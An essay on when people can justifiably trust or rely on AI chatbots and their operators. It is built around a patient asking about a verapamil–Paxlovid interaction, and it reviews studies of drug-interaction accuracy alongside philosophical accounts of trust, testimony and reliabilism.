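# Trust in AI systems and the organisations behind them: when to rely and when to stay vigilant

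## What is being trusted when people trust an AI system?

People now ask AI systems questions they once asked doctors, librarians or friends, and they often can't easily check the answers. Philosophers ask what it means to trust such a system and what would justify that trust. Psychologists measure how well people decide when to follow its advice, and regulators and outside researchers examine the companies that run it. Throughout, it matters both when people follow a system that is wrong and when they dismiss one that is right.

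Medicine is a good place to start because many people already ask chatbots (programs that answer typed questions in ordinary language) medical questions. By OpenAI's own count, over 230 million people a week ask its chatbot, ChatGPT, about health and wellness (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*). In an outside survey, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year.

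Suppose a woman who takes verapamil for her blood pressure catches Covid-19. A doctor prescribes the antiviral pill Paxlovid, and she asks a chatbot whether she can take the two together. When researchers asked ChatGPT this question, it answered that the drugs do not interact, MedCity News (2023) reported, but the combination can lower blood pressure dangerously. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one may well answer correctly. The example is still useful because pharmacists know the correct answer and a wrong one could hurt her.

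### What the answer depends on

The few lines of text she sees come from a socio-technical compound, a source made up of people, software and organisations that all affect its output. The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, controls much of the compound but not all of it.

| Layer | Who can change it | Can she see the change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | The operator, by retraining or replacing it | Sometimes a new model name; smaller revisions rarely |
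| Hidden instructions | The operator, at any time | Usually not |
| Search tool and the pages it finds | The operator picks the tool; website owners edit the pages | Partly, if the chatbot lists its sources |
| Company incentives and update policy | Executives, investors, commercial partners | Announcements and terms, yes; the reasons behind them, seldom |
| Outside testing and regulation | Legislators, regulators, independent researchers | Yes, if they publish and she goes looking |

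By "the AI", most people mean the trained model. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and its knowledge of drugs stops at a cut-off date. According to the review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, such models did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines published after the cut-off. Even specialists can't always tell which model they are using. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, ran the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients through ChatGPT-5 over two weeks. They kept the prompt and settings fixed but could not confirm that OpenAI had not changed the underlying model. The same model can also answer the same question differently. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction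 identification using large language models*, put each question to three older models nine times and found that the answers often changed.

Before her question reaches the model, the operator typically adds its own text, with instructions about tone, caution and which topics to deflect. Even a few lines can change the answers. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 230 consumer questions about over-the-counter painkillers, then repeated the test with a short reminder to check the dose, the timing and any missing information. With the reminder, the models approved fewer forbidden doses and more often identified questions that lacked essential information, though overall accuracy sometimes fell. The researchers added their reminder openly, but an operator could add or delete a similar one overnight, and the woman with the verapamil would notice, at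 most, that the chatbot had become more or less hesitant.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so the quality of their answers depends on what they find. In a test on Thai medicine questions, *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot cited Britain's National Health Service and the reference site Drugs.com, but also Pantip, a Thai discussion forum. ChatGPT and Gemini cited nothing, so a user could not have told good sources from bad. Models can also accept bad advice from a document they are given. According to eMarketer's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, researchers showed several models a discharge note that advised patients with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several treated it as routine guidance. When Kousar and colleagues supplied a sheet of correct drug facts, models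 became more accurate but also more likely to overlook missing information.

The company decides what the product is for and when it changes. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) describes the dedicated health product as a bid for a central place in personal health data. A company in that position gains from accurate answers, since patients who come to harm can leave or sue. It also gains from frequent use and from the records people connect, which may not favour telling someone to close the app and ring a pharmacist. Even a public change of policy can be hard to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI clarified that people should not use ChatGPT for personalised medical advice. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health to Bring AI Into Everyday Medical Conversations*, many people online took this for a ban on health answers,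 though OpenAI maintained that its core guidelines had not changed. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) warns that ChatGPT follows the shifting priorities of a for-profit company. The researchers behind that paper built a rival psychiatry chatbot, MIND, but their narrower point is hard to dispute. OpenAI has updated its models since they collected ChatGPT's answers in mid-2025, so the same questions might get different answers today.

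Outside bodies influence which problems the company considers worth fixing, although they do not write the system's answers. Their reach is limited. Blotske and colleagues quote the US Food and Drug Administration calling on industry and others to do more quality control of AI, because the task extends beyond the agency's remit. Independent researchers fill some of the gap. eMarketer reported that researchers who tested ChatGPT Health found it failed to recognise about 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies.

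The answer also depends on what the woman tells the system. Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedGuardBench* that a 400 mg dose of ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with impaired kidneys or someone taking the blood thinner warfarin. They tested whether models use such details when judging a prescription. Models without special training barely did, since removing the patient's profile hardly changed their accuracy. So an answer that is right for most people can be wrong for her because she left out a detail or the model ignored one, and she may have no hint that this happened.

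What people blame after a failure suggests what they had been trusting. In *Trust in engineering*, the philosopher Nickel describes ordinary reliance on technology as "linear but indirect", meaning that the user depends on the artefact and an engineer is responsible for it. After the Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907, people came to distrust the consulting engineer and his profession. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, people came to distrust the company and the government bodies that oversaw it. A chatbot resembles the Volkswagen case, with the added complication that the operator can change it after the user has come to depend on it.

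### Reliance, trust and vigilance

To *rely* on something is to act on the supposition that it will work or that the information it gives is true. Richard Holton, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts, holds that a person relies on something if they plan around its happening, even if they have doubts. If the woman swallows both pills on the chatbot's assurance that the combination is safe, she has relied on it, however uneasy she feels.

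*Trust* is an attitude of willing dependence on someone or something, at some risk. Most philosophers treat it as reliance with something added, but they disagree about what that something is. They also disagree about whether a machine can be trusted at all, or only relied on. The patient in the example trusts the chatbot if she is content to leave the matter to it, knowing that a mistake would harm her. Another patient who takes the same pills on the same advice only because the pharmacy has closed also relies on the chatbot, but doesn't trust it.

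*Trustworthiness* is a property of the thing trusted. It requires competence at the task and, in people and organisations, suitable motives or commitments. The 2023 chatbot was not trustworthy about verapamil and Paxlovid, however much its users trusted it. A user's trust might still have been reasonable if she had checked twenty earlier answers and found them all correct, because that was decent evidence, even though it proved misleading.

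*Vigilance* is readiness to notice signs that a source is wrong or dishonest, and to check when they appear. In the study that MedCity News covered, ChatGPT gave references with only eight of its answers, and it had made up every reference. A vigilant user who could not find one of the cited articles would phone a pharmacist before taking any medicine.

Some philosophers see a tension between trusting someone and checking on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way, and so no longer seems to trust the friend. But the same article accepts that a parent can lend a teenager the car, buy extra insurance and still trust them. Reading the leaflet in the Paxlovid box to check an AI's answer is closer to buying insurance than to following the car.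 In practice, too little checking is the more common problem. KFF found in a later poll that most people who use AI for health information feel able to tell true from false, but few verify what they read. According to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, about 42% of those who had used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a professional.

Reliance is *calibrated* when it matches how likely the source is to be right, either case by case or on average. Researchers measure this match in several ways, which do not always agree. If her chatbot is reliable on common pairs of drugs but unreliable on rare or new ones, she relies on it well by accepting its answers about the common pairs and asking a pharmacist about the others.

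### Trusted for what?

People seldom trust anyone without limit. Someone may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a small child. Philosophers call this three-place trust, *A trusts B to do X*, and most of them consider it the basic kind. Paul Faulkner disagrees. He argues that "A trusts B" is more basic, because an infant trusts its mother without having any particular task in mind. He may be right about infants, but an adult who asks an AI system about two drugs needs to know whether to trust it on that question, not just whether to trust it in general.

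She might, for instance, trust the model's pharmacology but not the company's privacy promises. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* reports that OpenAI has promised not to train its models on conversations in ChatGPT Health. She can look up whether verapamil interacts with Paxlovid, but whether OpenAI keeps its promise depends on how people inside the company act, now and under later management, and she has no way to watch them. She can infer almost nothing about how the company handles her medical file from the model's good record on drug questions, and a scandal over the file would not make the model's answers about drugs less accurate.

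"Pharmacology" is itself too broad. In the tests by Blotske and colleagues, models that had to say which of two drugs interacted with a third were right 82 to 87% of the time. When they had to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs, the figure was 69 to 80%. The painkiller test separates the tasks more sharply. Kousar and colleagues found almost the same overall accuracy for two OpenAI models, about 54% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for GPT-5.6-terra:

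| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6-terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted doses it correctly approved | 87.8% | 51.4% |
| Forbidden doses it wrongly approved | 48.2% | 14.9% |
| Questions with missing information it recognised | 9.5% | 78.6% |

GPT-5.6-terra is a much better choice for someone who mainly needs a warning before a dangerous dose, although it still approved about one forbidden dose in seven. A single accuracy score would not show why it is the better choice.

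### Two errors and their costs

She can act on a wrong answer or reject a right one. Whether rejecting an answer is the cautious choice depends on what the answer was. If the chatbot correctly warns her that the two drugs interact and she ignores the warning, she faces the same danger as if she had believed a false all-clear. If she asks about a harmless pair and doesn't believe a correct all-clear, she may go without a medicine she needs, as she may if she believes a false alarm.

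False alarms are common. Khosravi and colleagues found that MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, caught 92.3% of unsafe prescriptions but also flagged 38.6% of safe ones. In the intensive-care study by Ceylan and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 raised an average of 7.2 alerts per patient, compared with 1.1 from UpToDate, a standard reference tool. Nearly half of ChatGPT-5's 726 alerts concerned drug pairs for which UpToDate listed no interaction, yet it missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rated as major. UpToDate is not infallible, and the study used complicated hospital medication lists rather than a patient's question about two pills. Still, a person who has received several baseless warnings has some reason to discount the next one, even though it may be serious, such as a warning about verapamil.

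In an experiment with late-2024 chatbots, covered in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis from the chatbot. Those who used a chatbot identified the problem about 35% of the time, against more than 40% for those who used Google, although the models had strong medical knowledge. Refusing to consult a chatbot at all also has drawbacks, because for some users the alternative may be no advice. Pew Research Center found that 22% of Americans turn to chatbots for health because they cost little or nothing, and 15% do so to help decide whether to see a doctor.

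### Why "do you trust AI?" is an incomplete question

In a Gallup poll that PBS reported, about a third of adults who had recently used AI for health information said they trusted its accuracy, 34% distrusted it, and 33% did neither. The pollsters specified a task, providing accurate health information and advice, but not a system. "AI tools" covers everything from a model on its own, without search, to a product with access to a patient's records. Respondents also couldn't give separate answers for common and rare drug pairs, or say whether they had the model or the company in mind. Someone who answered "neither" may have been undecided, or may have had a different answer for each case.

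The woman with the verapamil has a narrower question: whether she can rely on this chatbot, in its current version and with its search tool on, to catch a dangerous interaction between two named drugs, given what she has told it about her health. Researchers could measure how reliably it does this, and the result would hold until the operator changed something.

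## Can a machine or an institution be trusted, or only relied on?

Suppose the woman with the verapamil takes both pills because the chatbot told her they don't interact, and her blood pressure falls so low that she ends up in hospital. She will probably be angry, but it isn't obvious whom or what she should be angry with. Some philosophers think she could only have relied on the chatbot, much as she relies on her bathroom scales. Others think she trusted its makers, the chatbot itself, or the people and software that together produced the answer.

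### Trust and betrayal

The modern debate goes back to a 1986 paper by Annette Baier, who separated trust from reliance by asking what happens when each goes wrong. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen explains her idea with the example of someone who walks past his door at five to twelve every day, which becomes his signal to go and teach. If the person doesn't appear one day, Nguyen may be late for class, but he has no grounds for complaint. If the person had promised to knock and didn't, Nguyen could reasonably feel betrayed. Baier thought that we can trust only other people and that we merely rely on objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alarm clock that breaks, which disappoints its owner but doesn't betray them.

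Baier argued that trust differs from mere reliance because it means relying on people to act out of goodwill, and not just out of self-interest or habit, so betrayal is the right response when they let us down. Critics soon found cases that don't fit. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism, without supposing that she feels anything for him. Richard Holton described a con artist who relies on his victim's goodwill to get her savings, without trusting her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Jones tried broadening "goodwill" to cover conscientiousness as well as kindness, but later gave this up because the word then meant little more than having some good motive.

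Katherine Hawley's account handles both cases. She proposed in 2014 that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The doctor has professional commitments whatever she feels about her patient, and the con artist's victim never committed herself to handing over her money. Hawley also wanted to explain distrust, which is more than the absence of trust. On her account, as Viehoff (2023) explains in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, distrusting someone means believing they have a commitment and declining to rely on them to meet it. So a neighbour who never offered to water the plants doesn't deserve distrust when the plants die.

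A chatbot looks like a poor candidate for trust on either account. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, lay out an argument that several philosophers have made in one version or another:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems lack motives, goodwill and moral obligations.
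3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

Mark Ryan concluded in 2020 that people can rely on AI but that any "trust" they place in it is misplaced, and that talk of trusting AI may deceive them about what it can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies behind it. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the document's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". As Zanotti and colleagues explain, the objection is that calling an AI system trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category mistake, like giving a number a colour, so it applies even to systems that work well.

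The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise seems fairly plausible for present systems, and Zanotti and colleagues assume it even though they go on to defend the idea of trustworthy AI. A chatbot can type "I promise to remind you", but if the operator replaced the model that night and no reminder came, it would be odd to say that the new model had broken the old one's promise. The first premise is more open to doubt, because philosophers arrived at it by thinking about friends, doctors and con artists. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that philosophers have never agreed on what turns reliance into trust even between people, so any one answer is an unreliable test for machines.

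### Trusting the people who made it

Perhaps the woman's anger makes sense because she was trusting people all along. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, attributes a view of this kind to Gloria Origgi. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge not to crumble really trusts the people who built it and those who are responsible for maintaining it. This explains why people feel betrayed without assuming that a bridge has motives. It also fits the public's distrust of the consulting engineer after the Quebec Bridge collapsed.

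Nickel thinks the reduction leaves something out. His principle is that if I trust something to perform in a certain way, I, or somebody I care about, must be able to rely on it to perform that way. When he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. No Honda employee fires it, and he doesn't rely on any of them to do so. By his principle, he doesn't trust them to fire it either, so it must be the car that he trusts to start.

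This proves less than it seems to. A driver can trust Honda's staff to have built an ignition that fires, just as a diner can trust a cook even though it is the food that might make him ill. Nguyen has an example that is harder for Origgi's view to explain. A climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope is asking what has happened to it since it left the factory, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't settle that. One could reply that the climber was responsible for the rope's upkeep, but then her trust in the rope would be trust in herself, which is an odd way to describe someone inspecting a frayed rope.

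Nickel proposes that people trust an artefact when they think it worth relying on and also think they are entitled to its performance. They express this entitlement by saying that the thing is "supposed to" work. A gambler who bets on heads has no reason to be angry with a coin that lands tails, but some irritation is reasonable if a vending machine doesn't accept the same coin, because coins are supposed to work in vending machines. Nickel's main evidence is that people get angry with cars that won't start and computers that won't print. He argues that if they had only made a prediction, its failure should leave them puzzled. That is suggestive, but people also swear at a table after stubbing a toe on it, without having expected anything of it. Nickel claims only that the attitude exists and that we can make sense of it, and leaves open whether it is ultimately justified.

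Origgi's view also has to account for systems that nobody fully understands. Engineers can usually explain what each beam in a bridge is for, but Nguyen notes that machine-learning systems often work in ways that their builders don't understand. Nguyen adds that Google Search draws on modules from thousands of researchers and institutions, that these modules use further modules, and that all of them are open to constant revision. The wrong answer about verapamil might have started with an out-of-date page about Paxlovid on a health website, which the search tool ranked first because many people visit it. The model might then have summarised the page accurately but left out the advice to ask a pharmacist, because of a hidden instruction to keep answers short. In this scenario, the website's owner has never heard of the woman, the engineers who built the search tool know no pharmacology, and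 whoever wrote the instruction only wanted concise answers. None of them told her that the combination was safe, and none of them could have known that their work would together produce that answer.

Even so, she could have trusted the makers to do several things that don't require understanding the whole system, such as testing the finished product on known drug interactions, telling users where it fails, and correcting errors that people report. If they skipped the tests, they betrayed her in the ordinary way. If they tested it carefully and it still gave her a wrong answer, the chatbot failed her, but nobody betrayed her. So Origgi's view explains part of what the woman depended on, and it explains less as the system grows more complicated and its behaviour harder to foresee.

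### Can a company have a commitment that none of its staff has?

Companies make most chatbots, and people tend to say they trust or distrust the company rather than its individual employees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers accept talk of trusting groups only if they can model it on trust between persons. Accounts of trust based on goodwill are hard to apply to a company, since it has no feelings towards its customers even if some of its staff do. Accounts based on commitment are easier to apply, and Nguyen takes Hawley's to allow trust in "group agents" such as nations and corporations because they too can commit themselves.

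A company's commitments can't always be shorthand for those of the people who work there. If everyone who had a part in OpenAI's promise not to train on health conversations left, and their successors never personally promised anything, the company would still have made the promise, and users could still complain if the company broke it. An employee who resigns also takes no share of the promise to her next job.

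A company can even commit itself to something that all of its decision-makers opposed. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to promise that the company will delete health records within a day of a user's request. They agree that it should make the promise only if the engineers can delete the records that quickly, the law allows it and the company can afford it, but each director doubts a different condition.

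| | Can the engineers do it? | Does the law allow it? | Can the company afford it? | Should it promise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes directly on the promise, the directors unanimously reject it. If the board votes on each condition separately and then follows its own rule, it makes the promise. Philip Pettit has used votes with this structure to argue that a group can hold a view that every member rejects. Each director may think the company has made a mistake, but the company is still committed to the promise.

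A sceptic could object that a voting procedure can't care about anyone's medical records. That would matter a great deal for Baier's account of trust, but not for Hawley's, which only requires the company to have a commitment. Viehoff reports that Hawley was inclined to treat an institution's trustworthiness as the same thing as its reliability. Miranda Fricker objects that institutions can have commitments and obligations, and that when they do, it makes sense to speak of trusting them. Fricker seems right. Imagine two companies that leak medical records equally often, one of which promised to keep them private while the other warned its customers that it might not. They are equally unreliable, but only the first has broken its word. Anger at that company can be appropriate even if nobody can identify a culpable individual, as Nickel says of institutions in general.

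### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen thinks people can trust things that aren't agents. He defines one form of trust as an attitude of not questioning that something will do a job. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept straight away that the thing will work, and also to brush off doubts about accepting this. Strong enough evidence can still change their mind. A climber will stop trusting a rope if she sees a cut in it, but she doesn't question whether it will hold every time she moves up the wall.

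A novice climber can rely on a rope without trusting it in this sense. She may have read that modern ropes practically never break in normal use, and she relies on one with her life, but she can't stop thinking about it. An experienced climber on the same rope can. In one training method, the novice climbs a little above her last anchor and jumps off, repeatedly, until falling bores her. She already knew that the rope would probably hold, but the training lets her put it out of her mind. Nguyen says that he lost this ability with other drivers after a head-on collision. His opinion of them hadn't changed and he relied on them just as much, but he couldn't stop watching them.

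People take the same unquestioning attitude to software. Nguyen goes to whatever events his online calendar shows and treats an empty afternoon as free. A memory researcher can publish papers on how fallible memory is and still trust her own, so long as she doesn't question particular memories, such as those of breakfast or a doctor's appointment. Similarly, someone who agrees that chatbots make mistakes may still accept each answer without questioning it. Philosophers disagree about whether she could check some answers and still count as trusting the chatbot.

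Nguyen argues that people can feel betrayed by objects because an unquestioning attitude lets them build outside things into their own thinking and acting. A failing memory feels like a betrayal because it was supposed to be part of oneself, and a phone or a car's steering can become nearly as close. A bookshelf doesn't, so its owner is merely annoyed if it collapses. Nguyen presents the details of this account as a first attempt, and the part about betrayal is the least secure, because a person whose steering fails is shocked but doesn't think that the steering wronged her. Viehoff suggests in defence of such accounts that trust may need only something weaker than full betrayal, a sudden reversal of what one had reasonably expected. That makes the account easier to believe, although Baier could fairly reply that she was talking about something else.

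Nguyen presents his account as describing one form of trust alongside the kind that Baier and Hawley describe, so both accounts may be right. Viehoff doubts that the disagreement goes away so easily, and cites Baier's example of the people of Königsberg, who supposedly relied on the philosopher Immanuel Kant to take his walk at the same time every day. Once they stopped wondering whether he would appear, they trusted him in Nguyen's sense, while for Baier they merely relied on him. But we can say without contradiction that they trusted Kant in one sense and not in the other, as long as we specify which sense we mean.

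Nguyen's sense of trust is more useful for describing what can go wrong with a chatbot, because a person who has stopped questioning a tool won't notice when someone changes it. For example, Nguyen and his wife keep a shared shopping list in an online document, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it. In principle, Google could change what they buy by adding or deleting an item. Nguyen calls people gullible in a new way if they build each new technology into their lives before considering what they are letting in.

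### The whole system

Warren von Eschenbach discussed the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how a deep-learning system reaches its conclusions, in a 2021 paper. Attempts to make models understandable have so far done little for most users. He thought it more promising to recognise that an AI system is one part of a socio-technical system, and that people will have more reason to trust the AI if that larger system becomes more trustworthy.

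This fits the case of the out-of-date web page, the popular search result and the clipped advice, since the fault lay in how the parts worked together. It is less clear in what sense anyone could trust the whole. The website's owner, the operator and the drug regulator never made a joint promise to the woman, and they don't form a group that could make one. On Hawley's account, then, she can trust some of the parts but can only rely on the whole. On Nguyen's account, she can trust the whole too. He says that when he trusts his shopping list, he trusts his wife, his past self, the software and the couple's routine for keeping the list up to date.

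Trusting the system as a whole also tends to leave nobody in particular to complain to. If the woman says the system failed her, each participant can agree and blame the others. Von Eschenbach's proposal is therefore more useful for identifying what needs fixing than for deciding who owes her an explanation.

### Should people stop saying that they trust AI?

Ryan's worry about misplaced trust is partly about words, and Viehoff addresses that part by asking which concept of trust people should use. He thinks the choice would hardly matter if everyone used the same concept and understood it. The risk is that people will speak of trusting AI in Nguyen's undemanding sense but still half-assume that whatever they trust must mean them well, which companies could exploit.

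Viehoff replies that the critics have overlooked distrust. If trusting an AI system is a category mistake, so is distrusting one, and the most anyone can do is decline to rely on it. Many people can't decline, such as a patient whose hospital uses an AI tool to sort emergency cases. Viehoff argues that when large companies with their own aims introduce technology that is hard to understand, people need to be able to keep an emotional distance from it and resent it. He thinks this need probably outweighs the danger of gullibility, though he admits that the answer depends partly on how people use words, which is hard to predict.

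Viehoff's reply is weaker when a responsible organisation is easy to identify. The patient can distrust the hospital, or the firm that sold it the tool, and Ryan would have no objection. The reply is stronger when she can't tell who is responsible, or when everyone involved did honest work and the tool is still erratic. She may then want to say "I don't trust this thing" without accusing anybody. A theorist who thinks only agents can be trusted or distrusted would have her say that the tool is unreliable. That gives the same warning without the resentment, so Viehoff needs to show that the resentment does some good. He suggests that designers may respond if the public treats their products as things to trust or distrust, but acknowledges that this argument needs a sound account of how such feedback changes design.

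Ferrario, writing in the journal *Minds and Machines*, takes reliance as basic and treats trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has to some degree, rather than looking for an ingredient that turns reliance into trust. Trust increases as the user spends less effort on monitoring and as they expect a larger net gain, which depends on how confident they are that the system will perform. His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays. Bob follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, as his colleagues do. But he also studies the documentation at length, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. Because of this extra effort, he trusts the system less than his colleagues do, though he relies on it just as appropriately.

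One advantage of this definition is that researchers can observe how much Bob checks more easily than they can find out whether he attributes goodwill to an X-ray reader. But the definition has some odd results. Since all reliance involves some trust, the patient who follows a chatbot only because the pharmacy has closed trusts it a little, which she might well deny. And if two people check equally little and are equally confident, the one who stands to gain more counts as trusting more. Ferrario concedes that some philosophers will always prefer to model trust in AI on trust between people, and that nobody has yet tested the quantitative framework systematically. He holds that moral expectations help explain how and why people trust but are not part of trust itself, so his account does little to help the woman in hospital who wants to know whether anyone has wronged her.

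### What depends on the answer

For her, the dispute matters most when she decides how to feel and whom to blame. If the company knew that its chatbot missed interactions like hers and kept quiet, she can feel betrayed by it in Baier's full sense. If it tested the product properly and published the weaknesses, she may still feel let down by a tool she had stopped questioning, but the company has broken no promise to her. If she took the pills as a gamble because she had no one else to ask, she was unlucky and was not betrayed in either sense.

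Critics of the phrase "trust in AI" fear that it will shift blame from companies to software. Viehoff cites some evidence against this: people who were willing to judge AI agents as trustworthy or untrustworthy were no more likely than others to hold them fully morally responsible. Someone who says she trusted a chatbot also isn't committed to blaming it. Nickel distinguishes trust from blame. The fact that a product was supposed to work may help to justify claims that the designer is to blame or that the manufacturer should pay compensation, but each claim needs its own support. To support them, she would have to find out who undertook to test the chatbot, who could have fixed it and what they knew.

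None of this helps her decide how far to rely on the chatbot next time, because it misses the same share of dangerous drug pairs whether she trusts it, trusts its makers or merely relies on it. A company's promise to retest the chatbot after every update does give her some reason to expect the next version to be as good as this one. How strong that reason is depends on how often the company has kept such promises, and Baier and Nguyen could agree on how to find that out.

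## What justifies believing what an AI system says?

Most of what anyone knows comes from other people. The woman with the verapamil has never tested whether it lowers blood pressure, and her doctor probably hasn't either. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that even experts rely on others in this way. One of his examples was a ninety-nine-author physics paper on short-lived particles. No author had the time or the skills to do all the work, and some couldn't have explained how their co-authors had done their parts. Each had good reasons to think that the others had good reasons for their conclusions, but didn't have all of those reasons themselves.

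Hardwig concluded that it is often more rational to defer to an expert than to think a question through alone, since a layperson who insists on her own judgement will usually do worse. In a 1991 paper, he added that deferring requires trust in the expert's character as well as their skill, because a skilled researcher can still invent data. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes two ways to understand what a team of physicists knows, given this need for trust. Either only the team as a group knows the result, or each physicist knows it even though trust in colleagues has replaced part of the evidence. The second option seems better, since the first implies that no individual physicist knows what the team discovered. But if trust in a person's honesty can replace some of the evidence, it isn't obvious what could replace it when the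 source is a chatbot.

### Testimony from something that may not mean it

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for any statement others may learn from, including a stranger's directions to the station. They disagree about when a hearer is justified in believing it. On one view, which goes back to David Hume, she needs reasons to think the speaker is likely to be right, such as a good record or relevant training. On the other, which goes back to Thomas Reid, she may believe the speaker without such reasons unless there are signs of trouble, such as a contradiction or a motive to lie.

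Hume's view seems to require more evidence than people have. A tourist knows nothing about the record of the stranger who gives her directions, and a child has to believe many people before it can understand what a record is. The tourist may have general evidence that strangers give honest directions, but C. A. J. Coady objected that most such evidence also comes from what other people have said. Reid's view requires too little. Elizabeth Fricker argued that it allows hearers to be gullible, and that they should always monitor the speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence.

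Hume's view applies easily to chatbots because it requires only that the hearer have evidence that what the speaker says tends to be true, not that the speaker have beliefs or intentions. If the woman has compared forty of the chatbot's answers about drug interactions with the printed leaflets, she has some evidence of this kind, but most users haven't done anything similar.

Reid's view is harder to apply to AI systems, because something has to justify believing what we are told by default. Tyler Burge justified it by arguing that a clear statement normally comes from a rational source, and that rational sources tend towards the truth. Before language models, almost every clear paragraph about verapamil came from a person who had learned something about it. A language model can produce an equally clear paragraph whether or not it is true, so clarity is now much weaker evidence of truth.

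Richard Moran offers a different reason to believe what people say, which is that they vouch for it. A friend who tells the woman that the two pills are safe together takes responsibility for the claim, and the woman can blame the friend if it's false. A chatbot can't take that responsibility. Its operator could, but OpenAI warns against using ChatGPT for personalised medical advice, which is close to the opposite of vouching for its answers.

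Even if a chatbot believes nothing, that alone doesn't prevent people from learning from it. Jennifer Lackey's best-known example is a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately because the curriculum requires it. Her pupils come to know that humans evolved, although she doesn't believe it. So a speaker can pass on knowledge she lacks, provided that what she says depends in the right way on people who have it. The example doesn't show that chatbots are like this teacher, but it suggests asking how reliably a chatbot's answers match the facts, which people can investigate without settling whether it has a mind.

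### The chatbot as an instrument

One can treat an AI system as an instrument, like a thermometer, and believe its output because it is usually right, without asking whether it is sincere. The philosophical theory behind this is Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if it sometimes produces false ones. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine, which will probably make another good cup tomorrow, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck.

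Durán and Formanek adapted reliabilism to computer simulations in their 2018 paper *Grounds for Trust*. Simulations go through far too many steps for a person to follow, so scientists could never believe a result if they had to check every step first. Under *computational reliabilism*, a person who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified. Durán has since extended the theory to other kinds of algorithm.

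Goldman didn't require people to know that the process they rely on is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask researchers for reasons, because a fault can sit anywhere in the chain. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated might start from a random arrangement of households. If the random-number generator is faulty, the results may be worthless even though the rest of the program is fine. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

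1. *Verification and validation.* Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
2. *Robustness analysis.* Researchers change the assumptions and see whether the result survives.
3. *A history of successes and failures* with earlier uses.
4. *Expert knowledge.*

They regard expert opinion alone as weak evidence because it can be idiosyncratic, and they consider verification and validation stronger. Each source needs its own support, and they admit they can't say where this chain ends.

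In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) use three broader indicators for AI: the system's technical performance, including the quality of its data; how well it incorporates established science; and whether the relevant community has tested and debated its results. During the pandemic, the company BenevolentAI used its system to identify an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug raised the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and the BenevolentAI team agreed to be cautious about recommending it to them. The scientists could debate this without knowing how the system had picked the drug. Chatbot users rarely get the same benefit, because no community of experts debates the individual answers they receive.

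Many people would rather look inside the model. Durán and Pozzi object that researchers usually do this with a second, simpler program that explains the first, and then need a reason to believe the explanation. If they use a third program to check the second, the problem repeats. This objection is in slight tension with Durán and Formanek's admission about their own endless chain. But tests of a weather model eventually compare it with a thermometer reading, and tests of a diagnostic system compare it with a biopsy, whereas a series of programs explaining each other can continue without being checked against anything outside the computer.

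Durán and Pozzi also ask whether doctors may keep relying on a diagnostic system that they have good reason to consider reliable after it classifies a cancer patient as healthy. If the system is right 95% of the time, its users should expect errors and can learn almost nothing from a single one. But if the patient had a rare type of tumour, the error might be the first sign that the system is poor at detecting tumours of that type. The 95% figure may then still be accurate as an average but too high for patients like him.

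### Which success rate?

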